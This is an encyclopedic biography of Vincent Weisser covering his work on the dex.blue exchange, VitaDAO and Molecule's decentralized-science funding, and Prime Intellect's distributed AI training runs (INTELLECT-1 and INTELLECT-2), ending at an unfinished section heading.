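# Vincent Weisser: from decentralized science to chief executive of Prime Intellect

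## Who Vincent Weisser is and how his career began

Vincent Weisser is a German entrepreneur and the chief executive of Prime Intellect, an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, offers tools for training AI models and releases its own models. He co-founded it with Johannes Hagemann, its chief technology officer. Earlier he worked on dex.blue, a cryptocurrency exchange, and then at VitaDAO and Molecule, two organisations that use the technology behind cryptocurrencies to pay for medical research.

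Weisser studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, which was founded in 2017. *Vincent Weisser*, his profile on the product-launch site Product Hunt, lists him at dex.blue by March 2019 and at VitaDAO by June 2021. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Prime Intellect, says the company was founded in 2023. Weisser was still speaking about decentralized science that year. Foresight Institute's *Vincent Weisser* page includes recordings of his 2023 talk "Why Decentralize Science?" and a 2025 talk on whether AI could solve science.

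In April 2024 Prime Intellect announced its first investment, of $5.5 million (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). The company released its language model INTELLECT-1 that November and INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. In July 2026 it announced a further $130 million, bringing its total funding to more than $150 million, according to a company statement on the website of Intel Capital, another investor. In October 2026 Palazzolo reported, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, that the July financing valued Prime Intellect at $1 billion and that the company was buying another startup. Weisser was still chief executive at the start of December 2026.

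### Some terms from blockchains and AI

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions kept in identical copies on many computers. The computers add new entries in batches, called blocks, under shared rules, and anyone trying to falsify an old entry would have to overpower much of the network. Users therefore need no central bookkeeper such as a bank. Ethereum, the blockchain on which dex.blue ran, stores programs called smart contracts as well as payments. A smart contract has its own address on the blockchain and can hold money, which it releases only under the conditions in its code. Users pay the network a fee, called gas, for every transaction.

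A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Some tokens work as money, and others also carry voting rights, which make a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) possible. Members of a DAO pool money and vote with their tokens on how to use it, and software on the blockchain carries out part of what they decide. A member's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they hold.

Weisser's later work at Prime Intellect involves building AI models. Each model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine its output for any input. INTELLECT-1 has ten billion weights. Training is the process of finding good values for them. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction.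 It repeats this an enormous number of times. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers use GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform thousands of such calculations at once. Some developers publish the finished weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Such a model is called open-weight.

In reinforcement learning, the error signal comes from scoring the model's own attempts at a task. The model tries the task, such as a math problem, many times. A rule scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People have to supply the tasks and a reliable way to score them, but they don't have to write out correct solutions for the model to copy.

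### CODE University

CODE is a small private university for digital product development. Thomas Bachem, a software developer and entrepreneur, founded it with Manuel Dolderer and Jonathan Rüth, with backing from two dozen internet entrepreneurs and investors. The Berlin Senate recognised it in July 2017. TÜV NORD (2017), a German inspection company that interviewed Bachem that November, described CODE as the country's first programming university. Bachem said CODE's purpose was to prepare students for work in the digital industry. It had about 450 students in April 2025.

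The evidence for Weisser's time at CODE comes from short speaker biographies. AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, from a 2026 conference, mentions CODE but not what he studied, and Deep Tech Week's *Vincent Weisser*, from another event, lists his subject as software engineering. Neither gives dates or mentions a degree. CODE did not exist before 2017, and Weisser was presenting dex.blue to the public by early 2019, so he may well have worked on the exchange while he was a student.

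### How dex.blue worked

Customers of an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange hand their tokens to the company, which keeps them in its own wallets and shows each customer a balance on a website. If the company goes bankrupt or misuses the deposits, the customer has only a claim on a failed business. Schwartz (2023) reported in *Decentralized exchange Vertex launches on Arbitrum with backing from Jane Street* that after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, users moved towards exchanges that do not take control of their assets. The people behind dex.blue had set out to remove the same risk three years earlier.

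The simplest way to remove it is to run the whole exchange on the blockchain, but that is slow and expensive because every order, change and cancellation becomes a transaction that costs gas and has to wait for the next block. As a compromise, dex.blue matched buyers with sellers on its own servers and used a smart contract on Ethereum to hold the tokens and settle the trades. The fullest description of the arrangement is *DexBlue*, an entry in IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency.

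A buyer with 200 DAI, a token whose value tracks the US dollar, might want 100 LINK, the token of a data service named Chainlink. dex.blue offered that pair, but the prices and amounts here are invented. The buyer first sends the DAI from a personal wallet to the dex.blue contract. The exchange doesn't charge for deposits, but the buyer pays gas, Ethereum's transaction fee. The contract then holds the 200 DAI and records which wallet may withdraw them.

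The buyer now places a limit order for 100 LINK at no more than 2 DAI each. The order carries a digital signature that only the holder of the right secret key can produce, and it goes to dex.blue's servers instead of the blockchain. If a seller has already offered 100 LINK at 2 DAI each, the servers match the two orders at once and pass them to the contract. The contract accepts only orders with a valid signature, so the company cannot invent orders. The contract then credits the 100 LINK to the buyer and the 200 DAI to the seller, and the trade is final once Ethereum has recorded it.

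The seller, whose offer was already on the order book, pays no commission. The buyer, who accepted it, pays between 0.20% and 0.25%, depending on their trading volume over the previous 30 days. On this trade, that is at most half a DAI. The buyer and seller split the gas for the settlement equally.

If no customer had offered LINK at that price, the order could still have gone through, because dex.blue also displayed offers from three other decentralised exchanges, Kyber Network, Oasis and Uniswap. It filled a limit order from whichever source first reached the customer's price, and could split one order across several sources. According to IQ.wiki, this system let users trade large amounts at "0% slippage", where slippage is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. That description is generous, because a limit order never fills at a worse price than its limit on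 any exchange, and the trader's risk is that part of the order does not fill.

dex.blue also let customers register a second key with the contract that could sign orders but not deposit or withdraw. A trading firm could give such keys to its employees, who could then trade the firm's tokens without being able to take them. A private customer could keep the main key offline and trade from any browser with a username and password. Customers could also save a recovery page to their own computers in case dex.blue's site went down. The page let them instruct the contract directly to block their tokens from trading, and they could withdraw the tokens 24 hours later. The delay protected the other side of a trade, because without it someone could have agreed to a sale on the servers and emptied the account before the contract settled the sale.

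The contract was also non-upgradable, so nobody, including the developers, could change its code once it was on the blockchain. This prevented a dishonest employee or an intruder from changing the rules to steal deposits. It also meant that nobody could fix a mistake in the code; the developers would have to write a new contract and ask every customer to move to it. Customers still depended on the company to run the matching servers, treat orders fairly and stay online, which is why descriptions of dex.blue call it a hybrid.

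CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, and IQ.wiki both list dex.blue's launch date as 12 September 2019. Weisser's Product Hunt announcement from six months earlier already describes an exchange where people could deposit and trade tokens, so an early version may have existed before the official launch.

The closing date of dex.blue is less clear. IQ.wiki describes the exchange as inactive as of 2022, and CoinMarketCap no longer tracks its trading volume, but neither gives a date or a reason for the closure. The tokens on IQ.wiki's list include those of Balancer and Compound, which first reached the public in June 2020, so dex.blue was still adding tokens at about that time. It probably closed between then and 2022.

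### Who founded dex.blue

VitaDAO's staff page lists Weisser as a former "dex.blue co-founder", and AI Engineer's biography gives him the same role. IQ.wiki credits the German entrepreneurs Magnus Hinkel and Raban von Spiegel with founding dex.blue in 2018 and does not mention Weisser.

No known company page or press report from 2018 or 2019 names the founders. The closest thing to evidence from the time is Weisser's Product Hunt profile, which lists a product called "db" from March 2019 and includes his own post introducing dex.blue. Product Hunt uses the word "maker" for people who worked on a product, not those who only recommend it. This is good evidence that Weisser was on the team before the official launch, but it does not show that he was a founder, since an early employee or a marketing lead could appear in the same way.

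The two sources that call him a co-founder may not be independent. Conference organisers usually print what a speaker sends them, and organisations often let members write their own staff-page entries, so both descriptions may come from Weisser himself. VitaDAO's page also describes him as the founder of Prime Intellect, so the entry dates from 2023 or later, at least four years after the events. But IQ.wiki's entry is no stronger as evidence, because it describes the exchange as it stood in late 2025, and naming two founders does not rule out a third.

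Both accounts could be true. Hinkel and von Spiegel may have started the company in 2018 and brought Weisser in some months later as a co-founder, which is common in startups. IQ.wiki places the company in Estonia, whose public business register might show who owned and directed it, but "co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning, and a person can hold the title without being listed there. Weisser was working on dex.blue by March 2019, but the title of co-founder comes from later biographies.

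### The evidence for the rest of his career

Much of the public information about Weisser before 2024 comes from staff pages and speaker biographies. These are reasonable evidence that he belonged to an organisation, because the organisation would know, but poor evidence of how much he did there. They also do not always agree. Deep Tech Week describes him as "leading AI ecosystems" at Molecule, while me.sh's *Vincent Weisser*, a profile that software assembled from other web pages, describes him as an adviser there and says only that he was "involved with" dex.blue. Deep Tech Week also calls him German-American, not German.

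Independent reporting on Weisser begins with his work at Prime Intellect. Rowe interviewed him in April 2024, named him and Hagemann as the cofounders and identified the main investors, but wrote nothing about his earlier career. Rowe's account of what the company would achieve came from Weisser and a company statement. Palazzolo reported the company's valuation, which its own announcement leaves out.

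Investors' pages are reliable on who runs the company but less reliable on dates. Menlo Ventures dates its investment to a 2025 "Series A", the usual name for a startup's first large round of investment, but the company used that name for its $130 million round in July 2026. The most recent source on Weisser's position is Exa's *Prime Intellect Executives* (2026), a directory that software rebuilds every day. Its entry for 1 December 2026 lists him as co-founder and chief executive. Such a directory can repeat old errors indefinitely, but all the other sources from 2026 agree with it on this point.

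Long interviews are the best source for what Weisser thinks, but they are less reliable for what happened. In *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a February 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he traced his views on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) back about 15 years, to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, appeared in 2014, so a date of about 2010 falls between the two books and is a reasonable estimate. This suggests that Weisser was interested in AI before he worked in cryptocurrency, though his own account is the only evidence.

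## Funding longevity research through VitaDAO and Molecule

After dex.blue, Weisser began using tokens to fund medical research. VitaDAO, a DAO started in 2021, funds research into ageing. Molecule, a German company, provides the contracts and software that VitaDAO uses to own the results. Both belong to decentralized science (DeSci), a movement to fund, own and publish research through blockchain tools instead of established funders and journals.

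VitaDAO's founders wanted to fill a gap in funding for new drugs. Public grants pay for basic research, and investors back companies that already have a promising drug to test. A laboratory with an interesting finding but no company often gets money from neither, a stage people in biotechnology call the "valley of death". VitaDAO's founding statement, *Hello world!*, argued that investors were pouring money into late-stage longevity companies while early-stage research lacked funding. proto.life's *Decentralized Science is Poised to Disrupt… Well, Everything* (2022) explained a further difficulty with longevity drugs. Regulators want to see a measurable effect, and it is very hard to prove that a pill makes people younger. Without approval, insurers won't pay, so investors cannot count on sales.

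VitaDAO raised its first money by selling its voting token, VITA, in June 2021. By August 2022 the sales had brought in more than $9 million and over 5,000 people had joined, according to a proto.life writer who was also a member. Members could also earn VITA by working. Adding timestamps to VitaDAO's YouTube videos paid 40 tokens, then worth about $48, and reviewing a proposed project paid 500.

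### The first grant

The first grant, of $250,000, went to Morten Scheibye-Knudsen's laboratory at the University of Copenhagen. The group had compared 40 years of Danish prescription records for 4.8 million people with how long those people lived. More than ten approved medicines seemed to be linked to longer life. Such a comparison cannot show that a medicine was the cause, because people who take it may differ from those who don't. The laboratory therefore proposed to test the three strongest candidates on human cells and fruit flies, and later on mice. Ortlepp (2021) called them only X, Y and Z in *Announcing the first biopharma IP-NFT Transaction*, to protect any future patents.

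*The potential of DAOs for funding and collaborative development in the life sciences* (Fantaccini, Grassi and Rampoldi, 2024) describes how VitaDAO handled applications by early 2023. Two or three members took on each application and questioned the applicants. Three to five senior reviewers then assessed it, and nobody saw their verdicts until all were in. If the reviewers were favourable, the team posted the proposal on a public forum, revised it after comments and put it to a vote on Snapshot, a website that counts token votes without the expense of recording each one on a blockchain. After a yes vote, the team negotiated the contract.

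The Copenhagen project was chosen less openly. *VitaDAO*, an early profile on the longevity website Lifespan.io written before the DAO formally existed, lists it as the first project and says later ones would be put to open votes. VitaDAO's page on the project, *The Longevity Molecule*, says the fruit flies were ready in April 2021, two months before the token sale. Token holders voted on the grant that August, but the organisers had already chosen the project.

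A university cannot easily sign a contract with a crowd of token holders, so Molecule signed with Copenhagen on VitaDAO's behalf. Molecule then created an IP-NFT, a non-fungible (unique) blockchain token that represents rights to a project's intellectual property and data, and sold it to VitaDAO on 17 August 2021. The token held a licence agreement for the research. VitaDAO could later sell it to a drug company, which would get the rights without having to buy a whole startup. The proceeds would go into VitaDAO's treasury to pay for more research, not to token holders.

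Token holders approved $250,000 for the first phase of Scheibye-Knudsen's project and kept the right to vote on another $250,000 for the second. Molecule's lawyers mistakenly left that condition out of the contract behind the IP-NFT. Scheibye-Knudsen finished the cell tests, went straight on to animal tests and produced a candidate drug earlier than expected, so VitaDAO owed the second payment whether its members agreed or not. *VDP-125* (2023), a proposal published under the pseudonym gweisha.eth, explained the error and asked members to authorise the payment. They approved it in December 2023, with 73.5% of the voting tokens in favour, 2.4% against and the rest abstaining. VitaDAO promised to check future contracts against its votes.

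On its project page, VitaDAO now lists its funding as $537,000 and describes the work as early preclinical research with no patent filed. The page's last update is from August 2021, so the description may be out of date.

### Who holds the votes

Voting power depends on how many tokens a member holds, so wealthy members can outvote everyone else. Fantaccini and colleagues name this risk of plutocracy as the main way a DAO can become centralised. In November 2022, one of them paid about $12 for ten VITA, the minimum for full membership, and got 0.000072% of the vote. Low turnout concentrates power further. In March 2022, 30 voters decided on a $55,000 VitaDAO proposal led by Weisser. Together they held about 986,000 VITA, an average of nearly 33,000 each.

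Anyone can buy VITA on an exchange, so the usual defense, that votes go to people who earn tokens by contributing, is only partly true. The senior reviewers are a better safeguard because a project has to satisfy them before it reaches a vote. They protect VitaDAO against bad science but not against domination by large holders, who also have the most say when members elect the "stewards" in charge of its working groups.

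Fantaccini and colleagues are more enthusiastic about VitaDAO than this criticism suggests, but their praise should not be read as an outsider's judgment. Their evidence came largely from interviews with ten people, seven of them founding members, and Fantaccini joined VitaDAO's advisory board after the study ended and before the article was in print.

### Weisser's roles

CoinDesk's *VitaDAO Closes $4.1M Funding Round With Pfizer Ventures for Longevity Research* (2023) credits Tyler Golato with starting VitaDAO. Golato is a biochemist who co-founded Molecule with the economist Paul Kohlhaas. The early Lifespan.io profile names Golato as a co-founder, along with three stewards and one other member, but not Weisser. A later VitaDAO newsletter calls Weisser "a founding steward", which fits someone who helped run the organisation from early on but does not make him its founder. He was leading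 proposals by March 2022.

Weisser later became one of VitaDAO's Guardians, a group of at most seven people with large VITA holdings who help steer the organisation. In October 2025 VitaDAO listed four: Weisser, Kohlhaas, Laurence Ion and Alex Dobrin. It also listed Weisser on both of its working teams, longevity and blockchain strategy. As of February 2026, Molecule's *VitaDAO* page omits him from the VitaDAO team, but it also omits Kohlhaas and Ion, so his absence is weak evidence that he had left.

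Weisser's clearest role at Molecule is his current one as an adviser. In July 2026 Molecule listed him as advising on "AI, DeSci and Ecosystem", alongside his job at Prime Intellect. Several people held positions at both Molecule and VitaDAO. This was a conflict of interest because Molecule supplied VitaDAO with services and at one point asked for a share in VitaDAO's IP-NFTs in return. Molecule made that request in a public proposal, so members could at least see the conflict.

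### Small grants and prizes

Weisser's best-documented work at VitaDAO was giving away small sums. In March 2022 he led a proposal to fund longevity research that an IP-NFT couldn't, since IP-NFTs can only fund research that someone might later sell. It set aside $40,000 to match donations made through Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, and $15,000 for grants to individuals. The rationale was that longevity research is a public good, so everyone benefits from it and each person is tempted to let others pay.

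Gitcoin's answer was quadratic funding, which gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their donations. The organisers calculate a project's total by adding up the square roots of its donations and squaring the sum. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave Weisser an example in a January 2023 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Decentralized Science, Aging, AI and Scientific Progress*. Two people give one project $10,000 each, and 20,000 people give another $1 each, so both raise $20,000. For the first project, the square roots add up to 200, and the formula gives $40,000, half of it matching money. For the second, they add up to 20,000, and the formula gives $400 million. Because that is far more than a matching fund could pay, the organisers shrink all the matches in proportion. From a pool of $40,000, the first project would get about $2 and the second would get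 the rest.

Quadratic funding is close to the opposite of VitaDAO's own voting, in which one person with 20,000 tokens has as much voting power as 20,000 people with one token each. It has a different weakness, since one person with many accounts can pose as many people. Weisser asked Buterin about improvements to quadratic funding and about Gitcoin Passport, a tool for checking identities.

Gitcoin donations also paid for the Longevity Prize, which VitaDAO ran with Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious science. VitaDAO's *Announcing The Longevity Prize* lists Weisser first among the five co-initiators on the VitaDAO side. Donors, with matching from VitaDAO, Buterin and Stefan George, provided $180,000. Most science prizes reward results, which doesn't help laboratories that cannot afford the experiments, so the first round offered up to $20,000 for ideas alone. Anyone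 could submit a proposal of up to three pages on a neglected area of ageing research and an experiment to explore it. A panel of 22 judges would use the best proposals to decide what the later, larger prizes should be for. VitaDAO's *The Longevity Prize* reports three winners and a later $20,000 prize for ways to bring more money into the field.

The grants to individuals became the VitaDAO Longevity Fellowship, which VitaDAO credits Weisser with starting. Students and people early in their careers could apply for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to attend a conference, visit a laboratory or do a small research project. After three rounds the programme had given more than $45,000 to 48 people out of over 200 applicants, according to *VitaDAO Funds Over 45k in Its 3rd Fellowship Cohort*, and the total later passed $65,000 and 65 fellows. When Weisser asked VitaDAO for another $10,000,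 one member supported the idea but wanted each fellow to report how they had spent the money, so that VitaDAO could compare rounds. The reply was a promise of a group call. Weisser did mention in his proposal that fellows had later written articles for VitaDAO and referred projects to it. That is a reasonable return on about $1,000 each, but it benefits VitaDAO, and nobody seems to have measured the benefit to research.

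### The case for decentralized science

Molecule argues for DeSci in an essay on its website. It says that universities and journals keep knowledge in silos, and that the older open-science movement asked researchers to share their work without giving them a reason to. It argues that tokens could provide that reason, and a public ledger would record who contributed what. A ledger can prove when someone entered a result, but not whether the result is true.

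Weisser mostly asked questions in his interview with Buterin, recorded at a DeSci conference in London, so it is less useful as a source for Weisser's own views. He did complain that too much of science centres on San Francisco and Boston. He asked what was holding back scientific progress, and whether Buterin agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen and others that it had stagnated.

Buterin answered that public goods lack a business model. He suggested that society pays for research only when the benefits are perhaps 10,000 times the cost, and that paying for everything above 100 times would already be huge progress. He thought the most interesting task for DeSci was sharing out credit. Each discovery builds on a chain of earlier work, but rewards tend to go to whoever took the last step. Buterin wanted, but did not claim to have, a system that would pass part of the reward back to the people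 who did the earlier work without encouraging anyone to exaggerate their contributions.

Buterin also favoured quick grants with few conditions, but admitted they work only for a while, because "eventually the Grifters kind of catch up". When Weisser asked about AI, Buterin was unsure whether one system would improve itself until it controlled the world or many systems of similar strength would keep each other in check.

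### Zuzalu

Two months after the interview appeared, Buterin opened Zuzalu, a temporary community that ran from late March to late May 2023 in Lustica Bay, a marina town in Montenegro. *Zuzalu Is 2 Months in Montenegro With Crypto Elites, Cold Plunges, Vitalik Selfies* (Nijkerk, 2023) described an invitation-only gathering of 200 people with sessions on cryptography and twice-daily jumps into the Adriatic. Longevity was another theme, and some participants were interested in "network states", online communities that hope to acquire territory and some of a country's functions.

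VitaDAO's *Zuzalu* page names Weisser and Janine Ledger as the core organisers, with Ion in support. It dates the project's start to 17 February, about five weeks before people arrived. The idea and most of the money came from others. Lifespan Research Institute's *Zuzalu* reports that a small group conceived the project and that Buterin started it and was its main sponsor, while VitaDAO records its own funding as $0.

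### Speculation and the turn to companies

Critics of DeSci worry that people buy its tokens to get rich. VitaDAO's founders say they designed VITA to discourage this by giving holders votes but no share of any profits. "You are not technically investing," one member told Fantaccini and colleagues. Yet on its page for the Copenhagen project, VitaDAO offers "savvy longevity investors" a chance to own part of the intellectual property. Holders can also profit by selling VITA for more than they paid.

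The problem is greater with IP tokens, which Molecule developed to divide control of a single IP-NFT among many people. The first sale was for a project by Viktor Korolchuk of Newcastle University, who was looking for drugs that help cells clear out damaged parts. VitaDAO had approved $285,000 for it within six weeks, which is fast by academic standards. Holders of the new token, VITA-FAST, could vote on which tests to run and how to license the results. Buyers offered many times the amount on sale, and Molecule took this as a sign of public appetite for the model, although buyers who only hoped to resell the tokens would have produced the same demand.

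There were doubts inside VitaDAO as well. *VDP-100 (Fractionalization of Newcastle-Korolchuk IP-NFT)*, the proposal for that sale, conceded "justified skepticism" about whether IP-NFTs were better than ordinary shares. VitaDAO often chose shares. Of the 25 entries on a project list it published, 12 are stakes in companies and seven are IP-NFTs, although the IP-NFTs received more money, about $1.9 million compared with $1 million. A later VitaDAO proposal would put the Korolchuk research into a company that can sell shares, with a separate association for the token holders. This change is sensible because investors and drug companies already know how to deal with such a company, but it gives up some of what was new about the original idea.

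### Results up to 2026

VitaDAO had its greatest success with the established industry in January 2023, when it closed a $4.1 million funding round with Pfizer Ventures, the drug company's investment arm, and several other investors. Pfizer Ventures contributed $500,000. VitaDAO told CoinDesk that it had put more than $3.5 million into projects in 2022 alone, but its list of projects adds up to only about $3 million for all years. The list is incomplete, and omits, for example, the $252,000 in Molecule's *ApoptoSENS IP-NFT* announcement.

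When Fantaccini and colleagues wrote, no project backed by a DAO had led to an approved drug. The observation was fair but early, because VitaDAO was under three years old and new drugs commonly take more than a decade. By August 2026, VitaDAO had funded more than 30 projects, and one of its companies had results from patients (VitaDAO, 2026). Rubedo Life Sciences, in which VitaDAO had invested $350,000, was testing a skin cream ingredient against actinic keratosis, rough, sun-damaged patches of skin that can turn into cancer.

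In the first 18 of 24 patients, the number of patches fell by 46% in four weeks on the treated forearm and by 11% on the untreated one. The trial is small, and both doctors and patients knew which arm was getting the drug. It also concerns a skin disease, so it doesn't yet provide much evidence about ageing.

Artan Bio, which is developing a gene therapy for a kind of mutation that cuts proteins short, is one company whose schedule has slipped. In a 2025 request for a $500,000 loan, VitaDAO members expected the first human trial by early 2027 (VitaDAO, 2025). By August 2026, the company had raised $1 million from investors and the expected date had moved to late 2027 or early 2028. Michael Torres, the Artan co-founder who led that investment, became an adviser to VitaDAO that June.

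VitaDAO was therefore still active in 2026, but its members were talking less in public. The general category of its forum lists 13 discussions last active in 2023 and only six last active from January 2025 to April 2026, most of which had no replies. Some of the conversation may have moved to its chat server. VitaDAO had also paused its journal, The Longevist, while it built an AI agent to select the papers.

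### What the $40 million counts

By one account, Weisser helped unlock about $40 million for research during his years in DeSci. VitaDAO's own spending is too small to account for that figure. Its listed projects total about $3 million. Molecule gives a "tokenized IP value" of $4.7 million for VitaDAO, but that is a valuation, not a record of payments. VitaDAO raised more, roughly $13 million from its early token sales and the Pfizer round combined.

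One has to count the wider network to reach $40 million. The Block's *Decentralized science platform Molecule raises $13 million in seed funding* covers the $13 million invested in Molecule itself, most of which would have gone into building a company. Tech.eu's *How Molecule is accelerating medical research through tokenised IP and decentralised biotech funding* (2025) reports that eight biotech DAOs had together raised $30.3 million with help from BIO Protocol, another Kohlhaas venture. The two sums total about $43 million. According to Molecule (2024), BIO Protocol separately raised $45 million in cryptocurrency and DAO tokens, which would exceed $40 million on its own.

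"Unlock" might also cover money that other investors later put into companies VitaDAO had backed. Gero, which uses AI to look for drugs against ageing, has raised $34 million in total, of which VitaDAO contributed $100,000.

The figure is therefore plausible as a total for fundraising around Molecule and its offshoots, but about ten times too high for the research VitaDAO itself funded. No public breakdown ties any part of the figure to Weisser. The programmes he led or helped to start (the prize, the fellowship and the matching fund) handled a few hundred thousand dollars.

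## Building Prime Intellect

Some of the people Weisser knew from decentralized science invested in his next company. When Prime Intellect introduced itself in April 2024, its investors included Tyler Golato and Paul Kohlhaas of Molecule and Scott Moore of Gitcoin (Prime Intellect, 2024). His co-founder, Johannes Hagemann, came from AI research and had trained large models at the German company Aleph Alpha.

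Sources disagree about the founding year. Menlo Ventures gives 2023, and so does *Prime Intellect*, an analyst's profile from Sacra. SignalBase, a site that tracks startup funding, repeats a report that gives 2024, which is probably the year of the public launch. By then the company had a test version of its platform online and had closed its first funding round, so the founders must have started some months earlier, and 2023 is the better date.

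The authorship of the company's research reports fits the two founders' titles. Hagemann, the chief technology officer, is an author of the reports on all three INTELLECT models, while Weisser is an author of only the third. Weisser explained the company to the press at the launch.

### The four-part plan

Weisser told Rowe that university researchers lacked computing power and that the Silicon Valley giants worked behind closed doors. "There's no middle ground," he said. The launch post set out a plan to create one:

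1. A marketplace where customers could rent GPUs from many suppliers.
2. Software for distributed training, so that computers in several places could train one model together.
3. Open models for language, coding and science.
4. A blockchain protocol through which people who contributed computing power, code or money would own the resulting models together.

The marketplace was already running in April 2024. Weisser compared using it to "finding a flight or hotel", with customer reviews of each supplier's speed and reliability. It has changed less than any other part of the plan. In 2026 customers could still compare prices across suppliers and rent anything from a single GPU to a large cluster, while Prime Intellect handled the setup and billing.

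Weisser expected distributed training to become necessary. He pointed to Google, which had trained its Gemini model across several clusters because "there's not enough compute in one place." But Google owned those clusters and could connect them with its own fast network. Prime Intellect wanted to do the same with other people's machines over the ordinary internet, which is much harder.

### How distributed training works

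In a data centre, groups of GPUs each work on different examples and, after every training step, average the changes they have calculated for the weights. Special cables make this exchange fast. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that the INTELLECT-1 team had at most 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between distant sites, roughly a thousandth of the speed inside a data centre.

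They used an existing method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Every server starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the text, for many steps. It then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights to get the net change in each. The servers average these changes over the internet and apply the result to the copy they all started from, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. They then start the next round with identical models again.

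Computers commonly store the change in each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, so one full set of changes for INTELLECT-1's 10 billion weights is 40 gigabytes. Exchanging a set after every step would mean 4,000 gigabytes over 100 steps. The team instead exchanged changes once every 100 steps and rounded each one to 8 bits, or one byte, which reduced the total to 10 gigabytes. Exchanging less often cut the data 100-fold and rounding cut it another fourfold, for a 400-fold reduction overall. The report's figure of up to 2,000-fold assumes an exchange only every 500 steps. Longer gaps reduce the data further but give the copies of the model more time to diverge.

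DiLoCo made the run practical by letting the servers exchange data less often. A training step took about 23 seconds, and sending 40 gigabytes after each one would have taken at least 80 seconds over the fastest available connection, so the GPUs would have spent most of their time waiting. With DiLoCo, the servers worked for 38 minutes between exchanges. When all the servers were in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds and the GPUs were busy 96% of the time. When the servers were spread over three continents, a typical exchange took 469 seconds and the GPUs were busy 83% of the time.

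### INTELLECT-1 and METAGENE-1

The main training run lasted from 10 October to 22 November 2024 and covered a trillion words and word fragments. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers, each with eight GPUs. The run began with four servers and reached 14, or 112 GPUs. Servers could join or leave during training. Each one sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any that had not sent one for six seconds. This worked well for single failures, but when four of 12 servers disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

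INTELLECT-1 was a modest model even for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores about 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that it lagged behind the best models, which were trained on about ten times as much text. They also wrote that their method performed comparably to ordinary training, but the comparisons don't quite establish this, because the other models were trained on different text. Training the same model again in one data centre would have been a better test.

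The run did show that the method works for a model of this size. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, uses INTELLECT-1 as its example of a community project and Meta's Llama 3 as its corporate example. Meta used 16,000 GPUs, more than 140 times as many as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak.

The INTELLECT-1 team thought volunteers could close such gaps. They noted that Bitcoin's network had grown from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggested that pooled AI training might one day exceed any single facility. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its computers, so the comparison depends on the ownership protocol, which was supposed to give contributors a similar reason to take part.

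The science part of the plan produced METAGENE-1, which the founders described as one of their projects in a February 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. It is a model of metagenomic data, which are genetic sequences from a whole sample, such as sewage, rather than from one organism. Public health agencies could use such a model to watch for new diseases. *METAGENE-1* (2025) reports the best results to date on tests of pathogen detection and on standard genetic benchmarks. The model also did well at picking out sequences unlike those it had learned from, as a new pathogen's would be. The researchers called the work an initial step and left its use in real monitoring to the future. The launch post had also promised models for materials science and for longevity drugs, Weisser's previous field.

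### INTELLECT-2

For its next model, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered computers better. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and each machine can do that without communicating with the others. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which outside machines generated the attempts and a central cluster, operated by people the team trusted, did the training. The outside machines did more than four times as much computing as the central cluster.

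The team started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that was already good at reasoning. Each round used 256 problems in math or programming, with 16 attempts at each. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0, including a program that passed only some of its tests. This rule was meant to keep the model from learning to collect points by memorising tests.

After each round, the central cluster sent out 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the outside machines. Meanwhile, those machines kept making attempts with weights that were two rounds old. In an earlier experiment with a much smaller model, delays of up to four rounds had done no harm.

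Anyone could contribute a machine, so the team needed protection against cheating. A contributor might, for example, save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as the correct model's. Each machine had to submit a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answers. A trusted checker ran each answer it examined through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than producing it, because the checker could process the whole text at once, while the original machine had to write it piece by piece. The checker examined only a random sample, but contributors did not know which answers it would choose. A formula assigned the problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones. The system penalised and removed machines that failed.

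The infrastructure worked better than the training. INTELLECT-2 beat QwQ-32B by 78.8% to 76.6% on a 2024 math competition and by 67.8% to 66.1% on a programming test. The two models scored almost the same on a 2025 math competition, and INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues explained that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement.

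They had also wanted users to be able to choose how long the model thinks. During training, the prompt gave a target length, and the model lost 0.0003 points for every word fragment above or below it. Missing the target by 1,000 fragments reduced its score by 0.3 points, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. The model had not learned to keep to the targets when the run ended after about two weeks.

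The report acknowledges 18 contributors, including at least one of its own authors and BIO Protocol, Kohlhaas's fundraising venture for biotech DAOs.

### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

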